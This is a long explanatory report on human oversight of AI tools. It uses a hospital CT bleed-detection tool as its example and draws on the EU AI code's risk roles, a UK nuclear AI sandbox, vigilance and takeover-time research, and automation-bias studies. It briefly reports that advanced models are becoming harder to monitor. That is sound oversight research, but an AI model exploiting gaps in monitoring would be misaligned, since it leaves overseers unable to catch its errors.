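Overseers in each part follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They pass on whatever they cannot fix themselves. For example, a radiologist might dismiss three false flags in a week, all caused by harmless calcium deposits. Each dismissal protects one patient, but the flags will continue until somebody with systemic authority takes the problem to the vendor.

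A hospital can use the framework to check whether each person it names gets the right information, in a form they will notice and can interpret, and whether they can intervene in a way that works in the circumstances. The safety officer described earlier fails the second check because they had no power to switch the tool off. A medical director who could withdraw the tool but never sees its error rate fails the first.

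Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT scans by filling in a template for each. This exposed some gaps in the arrangements, but they worked only on paper and did not measure whether organisations that use the template have fewer accidents. The framework is also much clearer about who should oversee the AI than about who is answerable if nobody does.

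### Four roles from the EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility more explicitly. The relevant chapter covers companies that develop models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of major accidents or loss of control. It doesn't apply to hospitals, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it binds only the companies that sign it.

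Commitment 8 of the code (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) divides risk management into four roles. The last column below applies them to the CT tool.

| Role | What the holder does | Typical holder in an AI company | Possible holder in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervises how the organisation manages risk | A committee of the board | The board's quality and safety committee |
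| Risk ownership | Manages the risk and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or of product, who passes narrower duties to operational managers | The head of radiology |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helps the owners, checks on them and carries out risk assessments | A chief risk officer | The clinical safety officer |
| Risk assurance | Tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Internal audit, with a radiologist from another hospital |

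"Oversight" here means the board's supervision of managers, whereas for Gaube and colleagues it includes a radiologist overriding a single flag. A hospital that used both documents would have to say which meaning it intended.

The code's most useful rule is that the executive who monitors risk must not also run the business that creates it. A head of radiology who promised the board faster reports has a reason to see a dip in the tool's accuracy as bad luck, and a safety officer who doesn't answer to that head has less reason to do so. The code lets smaller companies simplify some of the roles. A small hospital would probably have to do the same, but it could still have different people run a service and monitor its risks.

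The code also requires the company's management bodies to check whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement addresses a problem close to the one HSSIB found with safety officers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, covers how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four roles, as the part most in need of clarification, and relates them to best practice in other safety-critical industries. If a hospital adopted these roles, it would be using an idea that came partly from industries similar to healthcare.

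### What happened in the UK nuclear sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a proposed system in detail before anyone asks for permission to use it. ONR ran one on AI from September 2025 to March 2026, with other regulators and four nuclear organisations, including Sellafield and the company building Hinkley Point C.

They discussed two uses of AI. In the first, AI inspects X-ray images of welds and sorts them into "cleared" and "with defects". A radiographer then reviews every image with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. In the second, AI helps to characterise radioactive waste by estimating how runny a sludge is or picking out items that need a different disposal route. The weld system is much like the CT tool, except that under the plan most of the images it clears get no human review.

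Participants drafted mock assurance cases to argue that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. They found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with UK nuclear regulation. This result is modest because the participants were discussing designs, and nobody had yet collected the training data for the sludge system. Speeding up the use of AI was also one of the project's stated aims. ONR says that its report is not a formal regulatory position and that whether each system is safe enough will depend on the detailed design.

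Still, the three claims are a good structure for approving any AI system, and a hospital would also face several of the difficulties found in the sandbox.

### Approving one AI system, step by step

The hospital first writes down what the CT tool is for and the limits on its use. It might approve the tool to flag suspected fresh bleeding in adults, on two named models of scanner, as long as a radiologist reads every scan. It might exclude patients who have recently had brain surgery, since Gaube and colleagues list changes after an operation among the conditions in which such tools do badly. The document should also set the threshold for a flag, rather than leave it to whoever installs the software, because ONR treats the balance between missed defects and false alarms as part of the requirements. If the requirements are incomplete, staff may be unable to tell whether odd behaviour is a failure.

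This step should also establish how dangerous a failure would be and whether anyone could catch it in time. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, suggests sorting systems by these two properties. The regulators warn that a system can look harmless and still affect safety. In their example, AI recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbines. The turbines then trip more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so its protection systems have to work more often than they should. Similarly, a hospital might see AI that changes the order in which scans are read as a convenience, but if the AI misses a bleed, the patient could wait four hours for their scan to be read.

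The next step is the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. In UK nuclear regulation, the licensee must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. As part of this, it must compare the AI with the alternatives, including continuing without it.

The evidence can be hard to get. The target for the weld system is a 90% probability of detecting a serious defect, with 95% confidence. One way to demonstrate this is for the system to find all 29 defects in a test, because a system that found only 90% of defects would have less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If it misses one, the test needs 46 defects, and the system must find the other 45. ONR notes that real weld defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may have to consider synthetic images or data from other applications.

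Scans with bleeds are easier to collect. In the invented figures used earlier, 5% of scans show a bleed, so a hospital would see 29 in about 580 scans. But a tool that truly catches 95% of bleeds would find all 29 only 23% of the time, so a good tool would usually fail a test this small. The hospital needs a larger test set, and somebody has to pay radiologists to establish the right answer for every scan in it.

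A safety case can also rely on something other than the AI. For waste sorting, the current manual process sends no items to the wrong place, while the AI detects only about 80% of the items it should. The plan adds a conventional gamma detector to check the radioactivity of items the AI identifies. As described, the detector would not help with items the AI overlooks, so these need a separate safeguard, as unflagged scans do in the hospital. Research that ONR commissioned and published in April 2026 found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It also found that nuclear sites could use AI in many applications if they combined it with other technology.

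The hospital then names an owner, who should be one person with control over how the department uses the tool and enough money to run it properly. The head of radiology is the natural choice. Someone else should do the monitoring, partly because owners often stand to gain from approval. The UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, for example, estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million. The owner also has to confirm that overseers can do their jobs.

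After that, the hospital decides who may override the tool and who may suspend it. A radiologist overrides the tool for one patient, whereas suspending it affects every patient in the department. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions affected, informs the digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. The hospital also needs to give somebody on each shift the power to suspend the tool until the next day, because committees rarely meet at night.

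Switching off an AI system has to be safe as well. Air traffic control organisations often keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft, according to Gaube and colleagues. When a hospital switches off a tool that prioritises scans, the scans go back to the order in which they arrived, and the department needs enough radiologists to read them promptly. The person with authority to switch off the tool may not dare to do so if the department has cut its staff because the tool saves time.

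The hospital must also decide what the system logs. For each scan, a useful record would include the software version, the threshold, the probability, whether the tool flagged the scan, where it placed the scan on the reading list, when the radiologist opened it and what they reported. Without the version number, an investigator may be unable to tell which model produced a wrong answer. The hospital also needs the radiologist's report beside the tool's output to count how often the two differed.

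Finally, the hospital sets review dates and decides which events also trigger a review, such as a serious incident, a new scanner or a software update. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, but that the organisation needs a way to judge which ones do.

A trigger based on the error rate involves a trade-off between false alarms and late detection. Suppose the hospital reviews the tool after every 2,000 scans, which include 100 bleeds, and the tool normally misses five of them. If ten misses trigger an investigation, a tool working normally will be investigated after about 3% of reviews, but a tool whose miss rate has doubled will be investigated after only about 55%. Lowering the trigger to eight misses raises these figures to 13% and 79%. Neither trigger is objectively correct, so the owner and the safety officer should choose one before anyone has a stake in the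 result.

The count depends on radiologists finding the bleeds that the tool missed. A dashboard showing only how often the tool raises a flag would be nearly useless here, because if the tool caught 90 bleeds instead of 95, the number of flags would fall only from 190 to 185.

### The CT tool in four situations

The table shows how a hospital might allocate the work. "Answers" refers to accountability, not liability.

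| What goes wrong | Who must notice | Who may act, and how | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a bleed | The radiologist reading the scan; failing that, the emergency doctor if the patient gets worse, or the senior radiologist at audit | The radiologist reports the bleed and phones the emergency team | The radiologist for the reading; the head of radiology for the time and conditions in which they read it |
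| The model's accuracy drifts | The clinical safety officer, who compares flags with final diagnoses | The safety officer suspends the tool when the errors reach the trigger; the head of radiology decides whether to restrict it or restart it | The head of radiology, as owner; the vendor for any defect in the model |
| The vendor updates the software without notice | IT staff, through an automatic alert when the version number changes | The IT lead disconnects the tool or restores the old version; the head of radiology approves its return | The vendor for the failure to give notice; the head of radiology for any use of the new version without review |
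| The night shift is short of radiologists | The radiologist on duty and the night manager | The night manager calls in a colleague or sends scans to an outside reading service; the radiologist may refuse to clear scans faster than is safe | The executive who sets staffing levels |

In the table, the radiologist could be at fault for the missed bleed in two ways and the head of radiology in one. Whether this is fair depends on the conditions in the reading room. If the department allows four minutes per scan and the radiologist needs eight, the head of radiology is more answerable than the radiologist.

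A vendor update is the situation a hospital is most likely to overlook, because no single case looks wrong. The screen layout is the same, and the tool may even have improved on average, but the safety case was written for the old version. ONR warns that changes, intentional or not, can invalidate earlier evidence, and it wants supply contracts to support secure and traceable updates.

The tool may work perfectly during the night shift, but the safety case also assumed that a radiologist would read every scan with reasonable care, and that assumption has failed. Accuracy figures won't show this quickly, so the hospital needs a different signal, such as the number of scans per radiologist per hour. Gaube and colleagues point out that if the hospital sends scans to an outside reading service, that service may use a different AI system, in which case neither the hospital's safety case nor its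 logs would cover those scans.

### Where the allocation breaks

A hospital can complete a table like this and still find that it doesn't work, often because the owner lacks authority. Suppose the head of radiology "owns" the CT tool, but the finance director signed a five-year contract for it and the chief executive has told the local newspaper that it cuts waiting times. The head of radiology can suspend the tool on paper, but in practice would have to explain to two more senior people why the department needs extra staff next week. (Whether people use the authority they have is a matter of safety culture, which is covered later.) To guard against this, the chief executive could agree in writing, before the tool goes live, that a suspension by the owner stands until a safety review is complete.

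Authority can also be spread across departments. IT knows which version is running, radiology knows which flags were wrong, and the safety officer knows which incidents staff have reported. Each may do its job without anyone putting the facts together. Naming more people doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that having two formally designated overseers created a risk that each would leave a problem to the other. The CT tool's two clinical safety officers could likewise each assume that the other was tracking its accuracy. The allocation should therefore name one person for each thing that somebody must notice, and a deputy to cover absences.

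Vendors can withhold the information that all of this depends on. A hospital might ask how the tool performs on patients over 80, which scans the developers used for training, or what changed in the latest update, and the vendor might reply that the answer is a trade secret. ONR expects intellectual property to cause similar problems when nuclear licensees ask suppliers for evidence, and advises licensees to address them early in the relationship. The organisations in the sandbox gained little experience of such problems, though, because they planned to develop the weld and sludge systems in-house.

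A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. A hospital, for example, can make the purchase conditional on advance notice of updates, results for particular patient groups, access to the logs and the right to test each new version on its own scans. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can run its own tests and approve a narrower use, or buy another product. A hospital that has already signed and moved its staff elsewhere has fewer options, and its safety officer may have to judge the tool without knowing which model is running.

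## What a human in the loop has to do, and what makes it impossible

Even if the vendor gives the hospital everything it asked for, including the version number, the logs and results for each group of patients, someone still has to catch the tool's mistakes. That person must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide whether to override the tool, and act before the patient comes to harm. Someone who manages each step nine times out of ten stops only about two-thirds of the mistakes (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

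### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or what follows from it. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks this, and so does one whose objections nobody acts on.
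- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: they can choose any course open to them and carry it out. People lose this when they are badly short of sleep, but also when a job such as watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
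- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests due weight.

Philosophers commonly treat the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore say that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If a hospital leaves its radiologist without the power or knowledge to stop an error, it loses its safeguard and, on this account, also the person it might have blamed. (Whether blame after an accident follows this logic comes later.)

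In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

The four conditions help identify what is missing, but they don't set a threshold for an inspector to apply. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because the amount needed differs between, for example, a factory robot and a university admissions tool.

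### Noticing that something is wrong

To notice an error, a person needs to be paying attention and needs some sign that the situation isn't normal. Reliable automation makes both less likely. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and cockpits. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and do the tasks the designers couldn't automate. But research on vigilance had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

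Bainbridge concluded that an alarm system has to do this kind of watching, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. A hospital's record of a radiologist's approval beside every scan has the same weakness.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch the road for hazards. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Their reactions also slowed, and they found the task demanding and stressful.

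A follow-up study tested 60 drivers on hazards the automation could not detect, such as vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions. Electronics360 reports that their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. Greenlee said in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers must stay alert until such systems are completely reliable, but clearly don't.

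A radiologist is better placed than these drivers, because reading a scan is an active task. Bainbridge notes that people who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they use to control it. But a radiologist who only glances at unflagged scans is monitoring for a rare event. In the invented figures used earlier, 5 of the 1,810 unflagged scans show a bleed, or one in 362. A radiologist who gets 50 unflagged scans per shift would see a bleed about once every seven shifts.

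### Working out what is wrong

After noticing something odd, a person needs to know what the system is doing and what state the process is in. Building up this knowledge takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. They may also be out of practice, as discussed below.

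Automation can also hide evidence of a developing fault. A control system that compensates for the fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and by then the operator may be unable to recover control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The CT tool doesn't fail obviously when it misses a bleed, because the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient.

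A more basic difficulty arises when an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task. A human must then judge which of the computer's decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The overseer can't check the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The FAA staff who review SMART's traffic recommendations are presumably in this position, since nobody can combine 200 streams of data in their head.

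The radiologist partly avoids the problem because they can look at the same scan and form their own view. Sterz and colleagues expect that expertise in the task, and displays that explain the output, will help people recognise when an output is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the most advanced AI models.

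### Deciding whether to override

By this stage the radiologist suspects that the tool is wrong, but the tool may be right. They need a judgement of their own to set against its output, and a reason to act on it. Sterz and colleagues warn that seeing the output first can pull a person's judgement towards it, and suggest showing it only after they have reached their own view. (The next section covers how often people follow wrong advice.)

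The organisation can also discourage people from overriding the tool. If radiologists have to file a report when they overrule it but not when they agree with it, they may accept a doubtful output because they don't think they could justify changing it. Sterz and colleagues make the general point that accountability can make people more careful, but can also make them avoid decisions they would have to explain.

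Conflicting roles also undermine oversight. For example, a hiring manager may have to both invite the best candidates and correct unfair treatment by the AI. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Similarly, a radiologist measured on scans per hour has to choose between speed and careful checking at every doubtful scan.

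Some operators override automation too much. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She thought the job itself helped explain this, because watching is boring but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives people no chance to keep up the skills they would need in an emergency.

### Acting in time

The most precise evidence about the last step comes from research on drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants to examine how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after the car asked them to take over or a critical event occurred. The 520 mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 76 metres in that time.

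The conditions made a large difference:

| Comparison within the same studies | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning only | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers who have more time to take over from automation use more of it, perhaps to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily worse than a fast one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times, but that shorter times were associated with harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes.

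These averages probably make drivers look safer than they are. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the means left out participants who never reacted. Most of the studies also tested the same people more than once, so the averages reflect the improvement on the second takeover, while a real driver may meet their first emergency after months of uneventful travel. Nearly all the studies used simulators, so the exact times may not apply to real roads.

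The crash of March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, shows how little time a person can have to intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) reconstructs the crash from the findings of US accident investigators. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber expected the employee in the driver's seat to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, without touching either.

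| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The driver was looking down, away from the road |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, then spent 4.1 seconds putting her in the wrong categories |
| 1.5 seconds | The system first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The system first warned the driver |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver took the wheel |

Nobody could have acted on a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Even a warning at 1.5 seconds would have given the driver only a little over half the average takeover time. A driver watching the road might have seen the pedestrian without any warning, but the vigilance research suggests that Uber should not have counted on a driver to still be watching after 19 minutes with nothing to do.

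Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between machine and person, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They find failures in the first four categories before the crash, so an investigation that looked only at the inattentive driver would have missed the failures in the other three.

### From bare monitoring to full interaction

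How much a person can do also depends on where the system consults them. Chiodo and colleagues describe this using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. They treat the AI and its workflow as a machine and the human as an "oracle" that the machine consults at certain points. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the human's answer can change which outputs are still possible, and the power to stop the machine doesn't count.

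| Set-up | Real queries | In mathematical terms | Planning a car journey | Reading a head CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only let the machine continue or stop it | A total function, whose result doesn't depend on the human | The driver accepts or rejects a single route | The tool writes the report, and the radiologist can only block it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | A many-one reduction | The driver picks one of several routes | The tool highlights regions, and the radiologist decides on the diagnosis |
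| Involved interaction | Several, with no limit fixed in advance | A Turing reduction | The driver and the software work out times, stops and roads together | The radiologist marks a region, the tool analyses it again and asks about recent surgery, and so on |

Chiodo and colleagues classify the human oversight of the Uber car as trivial monitoring. The driver could brake or steer, which ended the automated driving, but could not correct the system when it misidentified the pedestrian as a vehicle.

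With this distinction, regulators can ask whether the human's input can change the output, which is a sharper question than whether there is a human in the loop. If a hospital required a radiologist to click through five screens for every scan, but none of the clicks could alter the report, this would still be trivial monitoring. An inspector could test the system by changing the radiologist's inputs and seeing whether the report changes. But if a few changes had no effect, that wouldn't prove that no input matters, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that classifying a real system can be hard.

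The mathematics also leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but a person who can answer twenty questions can't choose from a list that long.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction when it is feasible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. Its drawbacks include fatigue and the build-up of small biases over many decisions. The researchers also claim it brings an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. With endpoint action, the machine's reasoning is opaque, but the radiologist clearly made the final choice. An investigator can follow the exchange in an involved interaction, but may be unable to tell which of a dozen human and machine contributions caused an error.

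The trade-off is real, but it may be weaker than they suggest. If the hospital logs every question and answer, an investigator can run the case again with one answer changed and see whether the diagnosis changes. This won't work well when several answers mattered only in combination, or when the software has changed since. The clear attribution in an endpoint action can also mislead, because it shows who approved the output last, not who could have prevented the error. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, several people can be responsible for the same outcome, so failing to find one decisive contribution doesn't mean nobody was responsible.

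### When a human check adds more errors than it removes

Even a person with real power to change the output can make matters worse. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, d the share of those errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. The error rate after the human check is:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The final error rate is the share of outputs where the overseer misses an AI error plus the share where the overseer adds a new one. Suppose the overseer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the final error rate is 0.4% + 0.99% = 1.39%, which is worse than the AI alone. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the final rate is 2% + 0.95% = 2.95%, which is much better than the AI alone.

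The check reduces errors when the overseer corrects more of them than they add, so when pd > (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p > f / (d + f)

With these figures, the break-even point is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%. A useful overseer can therefore become harmful when the AI system improves, even if the overseer performs as well as before. If the overseer also becomes less watchful as errors become rarer, and d falls to 30%, the break-even point rises to about 3.2%.

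The CT tool in the invented example is wrong on 5% of its 2,000 scans. Applying the same d and f to both kinds of error gives these results:

| | Tool alone | After the radiologist's check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 5 | About 3 |
| False alarms | 95 | About 56 |
| All errors | 100 | 59 |

Counting errors this way treats a missed bleed as no worse than a false alarm, which few patients would accept. On unflagged scans, the radiologist can catch missed bleeds but may add false alarms. If a missed bleed is k times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point for these scans falls to f / (f + kd), or about 0.17% when k is 10. The tool is wrong on 0.28% of the scans it leaves unflagged, so it is worth having the radiologist read them, though it would not be if the two errors were equally bad.

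The effect is reversed on flagged scans, where the radiologist removes false alarms but may dismiss a real bleed. The break-even point rises to kf / (kf + d). If k is 10, this is about 14%, and since half the flags are wrong, the check still does more good than harm. If k is 100, the break-even point is 62.5%, and a radiologist who dismisses flags does more harm than good, even though 57 of the 58 or so dismissals are correct. The hospital might then require a second opinion for dismissing a flag but not for adding one.

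Gaube and colleagues rank three aims for oversight from least to most demanding: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which the person and the AI together can do better than either alone. The formula compares the pair only with the AI, so to claim synergy, the hospital would also need to know how often its radiologists are wrong without the tool.

### Minutes per case

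The value of d depends on how much time the overseer has. If a proper check takes t minutes and N cases arrive in a shift, an overseer with T minutes can properly check at most T / (N × t) of the cases.

An eight-hour shift, less an hour for breaks and phone calls, leaves 420 minutes. If a proper reading takes eight minutes, one radiologist can read 52 scans. If 105 scans arrive, the hospital needs two radiologists. With only one, it can have every scan read in four minutes or half of them read properly. If the radiologist properly checks a random half and the hospital accepts the tool's output for the rest, the error rate in the 5% example falls to about 4%, whereas checking every scan properly would reduce it to 2.95%. Reading every scan in four minutes could do better or worse than checking half properly, depending on how far d falls when people hurry, which a hospital would have to measure.

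In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

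A hospital could similarly direct its radiologists to the scans the tool is most likely to get wrong. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the features that can help overseers. But it works only if the hospital can identify those scans better than chance. If the hospital selects scans by the tool's own probability score, a bleed that the tool gives a 1% probability will never reach a radiologist.

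### Why keep a human anyway

People can still be a useful safeguard. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught the errors of automated systems. They also report hopes that people are better at judging unusual cases and taking ethical considerations into account. Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, so the senior radiologist who reviews a month of errors is better placed than the driver with two seconds to act.

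*Human factors* is the study of how people work with machines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the field's habit of treating variation in human performance as a defect to control. It argues that few of the field's own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. For example, a radiologist using the CT tool may look at a scan again after hearing that the patient takes blood thinners, although no protocol for the tool mentions it.

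The arithmetic also supports keeping an overseer as insurance, because the tool's error rate, p, is not known for certain and can change. The overseer who raises the error rate from 1% to 1.39% would lower it from 10% to 4.9% if a new scanner made the tool that much less accurate. Keeping them reduces total errors if the tool spends more than about 7% of its time in this worse state. But the calculation assumes that they still catch 60% of errors after a long period in which the tool was nearly always right, and the research on vigilance gives reason to doubt that.

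### When oversight cannot work

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible. In those cases, an organisation has to change the system or how it is used, because appointing another overseer won't help.

An organization can slow the system down. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For example, an air traffic tool could issue fewer recommendations per hour. A hospital has less room to do this, because a delayed scan can itself harm a patient.

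One option is to narrow what the AI is used for. The CT tool might highlight suspect regions without changing the reading order, so that a missed bleed doesn't also push the patient down the queue. Sterz and colleagues describe a more technical method, "conformal prediction", in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. This method reserves the person's time for uncertain cases, but nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

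Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution when stopping is simple and cheap. The CT tool, for example, could switch itself off when it receives images from a scanner that the hospital hasn't approved. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. A person who has several minutes can work out what is happening and respond. For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost.

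If no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said the process should not be built. A hospital that doesn't have the staff to read unflagged scans properly, and has no evidence that the tool is safe without that reading, should not use the tool to clear scans.

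## How often people accept wrong advice from AI

The previous section assumed that an overseer corrects 60% of the AI's errors. Researchers have measured the real share by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice, or by selecting cases that a commercial product got wrong. Most of this work has used medical images, especially mammograms (breast X-rays).

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the CT tool highlighted a harmless calcium deposit. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist skims an unflagged scan and overlooks a bleed.

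A radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI did not flag might have missed it without the AI too. Researchers therefore need to measure how often people miss the same cases unaided before attributing such errors to automation bias.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and knee scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

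| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could mean calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

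The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the table can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. Harder images could explain some of the drop of 37 to 60 percentage points, but probably not all of it. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps and an error of one step may not change what happens to the patient.

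Wang and colleagues (2023) did compare readings with and without AI. They had 40 clinicians look for a torn ligament on MRI scans of 200 knees, in a randomised crossover design, which means that the same clinicians worked under both conditions. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI, according to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. (The most experienced radiologists in the table above have the same figure by coincidence.)

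That percentage is a share of errors, not a share of wrong suggestions that the clinicians accepted. It also doesn't show that the AI made them worse overall. Suppose a group makes 40 errors unaided and 22 with AI, and 10 of the 22 come from following wrong advice. Automation bias then accounts for 45.5% of the errors made with AI, even though the AI has nearly halved the total.

### Cancers the software did not mark

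For the CT tool, errors of omission matter most, because nobody gets a warning when it misses a bleed. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error with a commercial product. Ten readers from the English NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score of up to 100.

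Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the software had missed 14 of those. The median reader found 71% of the 14 (ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer fixations on these cases in the second round, when readers had AI, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. This fits the idea that readers search less thoroughly when the software marks nothing, but the difference is small.

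On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when unaided. Only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three marks. Perhaps the marks' low scores (35, 35 and 10) reassured the readers.

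Every reader worked without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second reading. But familiarity would normally improve people's performance, and they did much worse on the missed cancers on the second reading.

Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This narrower search is efficient if the AI marks the right places, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

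### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two

These experiments focus on cases in which the AI was wrong. An organisation also needs to know how well people and AI perform together across all cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

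People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the individual results are. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

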